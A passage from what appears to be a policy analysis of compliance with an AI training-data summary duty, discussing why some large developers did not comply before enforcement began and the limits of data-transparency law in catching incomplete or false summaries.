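The result weakens the argument that small companies cannot cope with such rules, since small teams had complied while some of the richest companies had not. A likely reason for the noncompliance is that the Commission could not enforce the duty until August 2026, so a company that ignored it risked only criticism, much as under a voluntary commitment. The Act also gives developers until August 2027 to document models already on the market when the duty began. That may be part of the explanation, but it is a less likely reason because leading labs released several major models after the duty began.

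Enforcement would not solve every problem. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies a "specification gap" between what data-transparency laws require and what their stated aims would need. For example, a writer who wants to know whether a company trained on her book needs a way to search the training data for it, and a general description of sources will not tell her.

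Regulators would also struggle to catch a false summary. A model can learn from a text without reproducing it, so an outsider who tests the finished model may find no trace of data that the company left out of the summary. If a company shares samples of its data, an expert can test whether the model was trained on them, but this cannot show that the summary is complete. Shen and colleagues expect some challenges will have to come from data suppliers, workers or consumers who know a summary is wrong.
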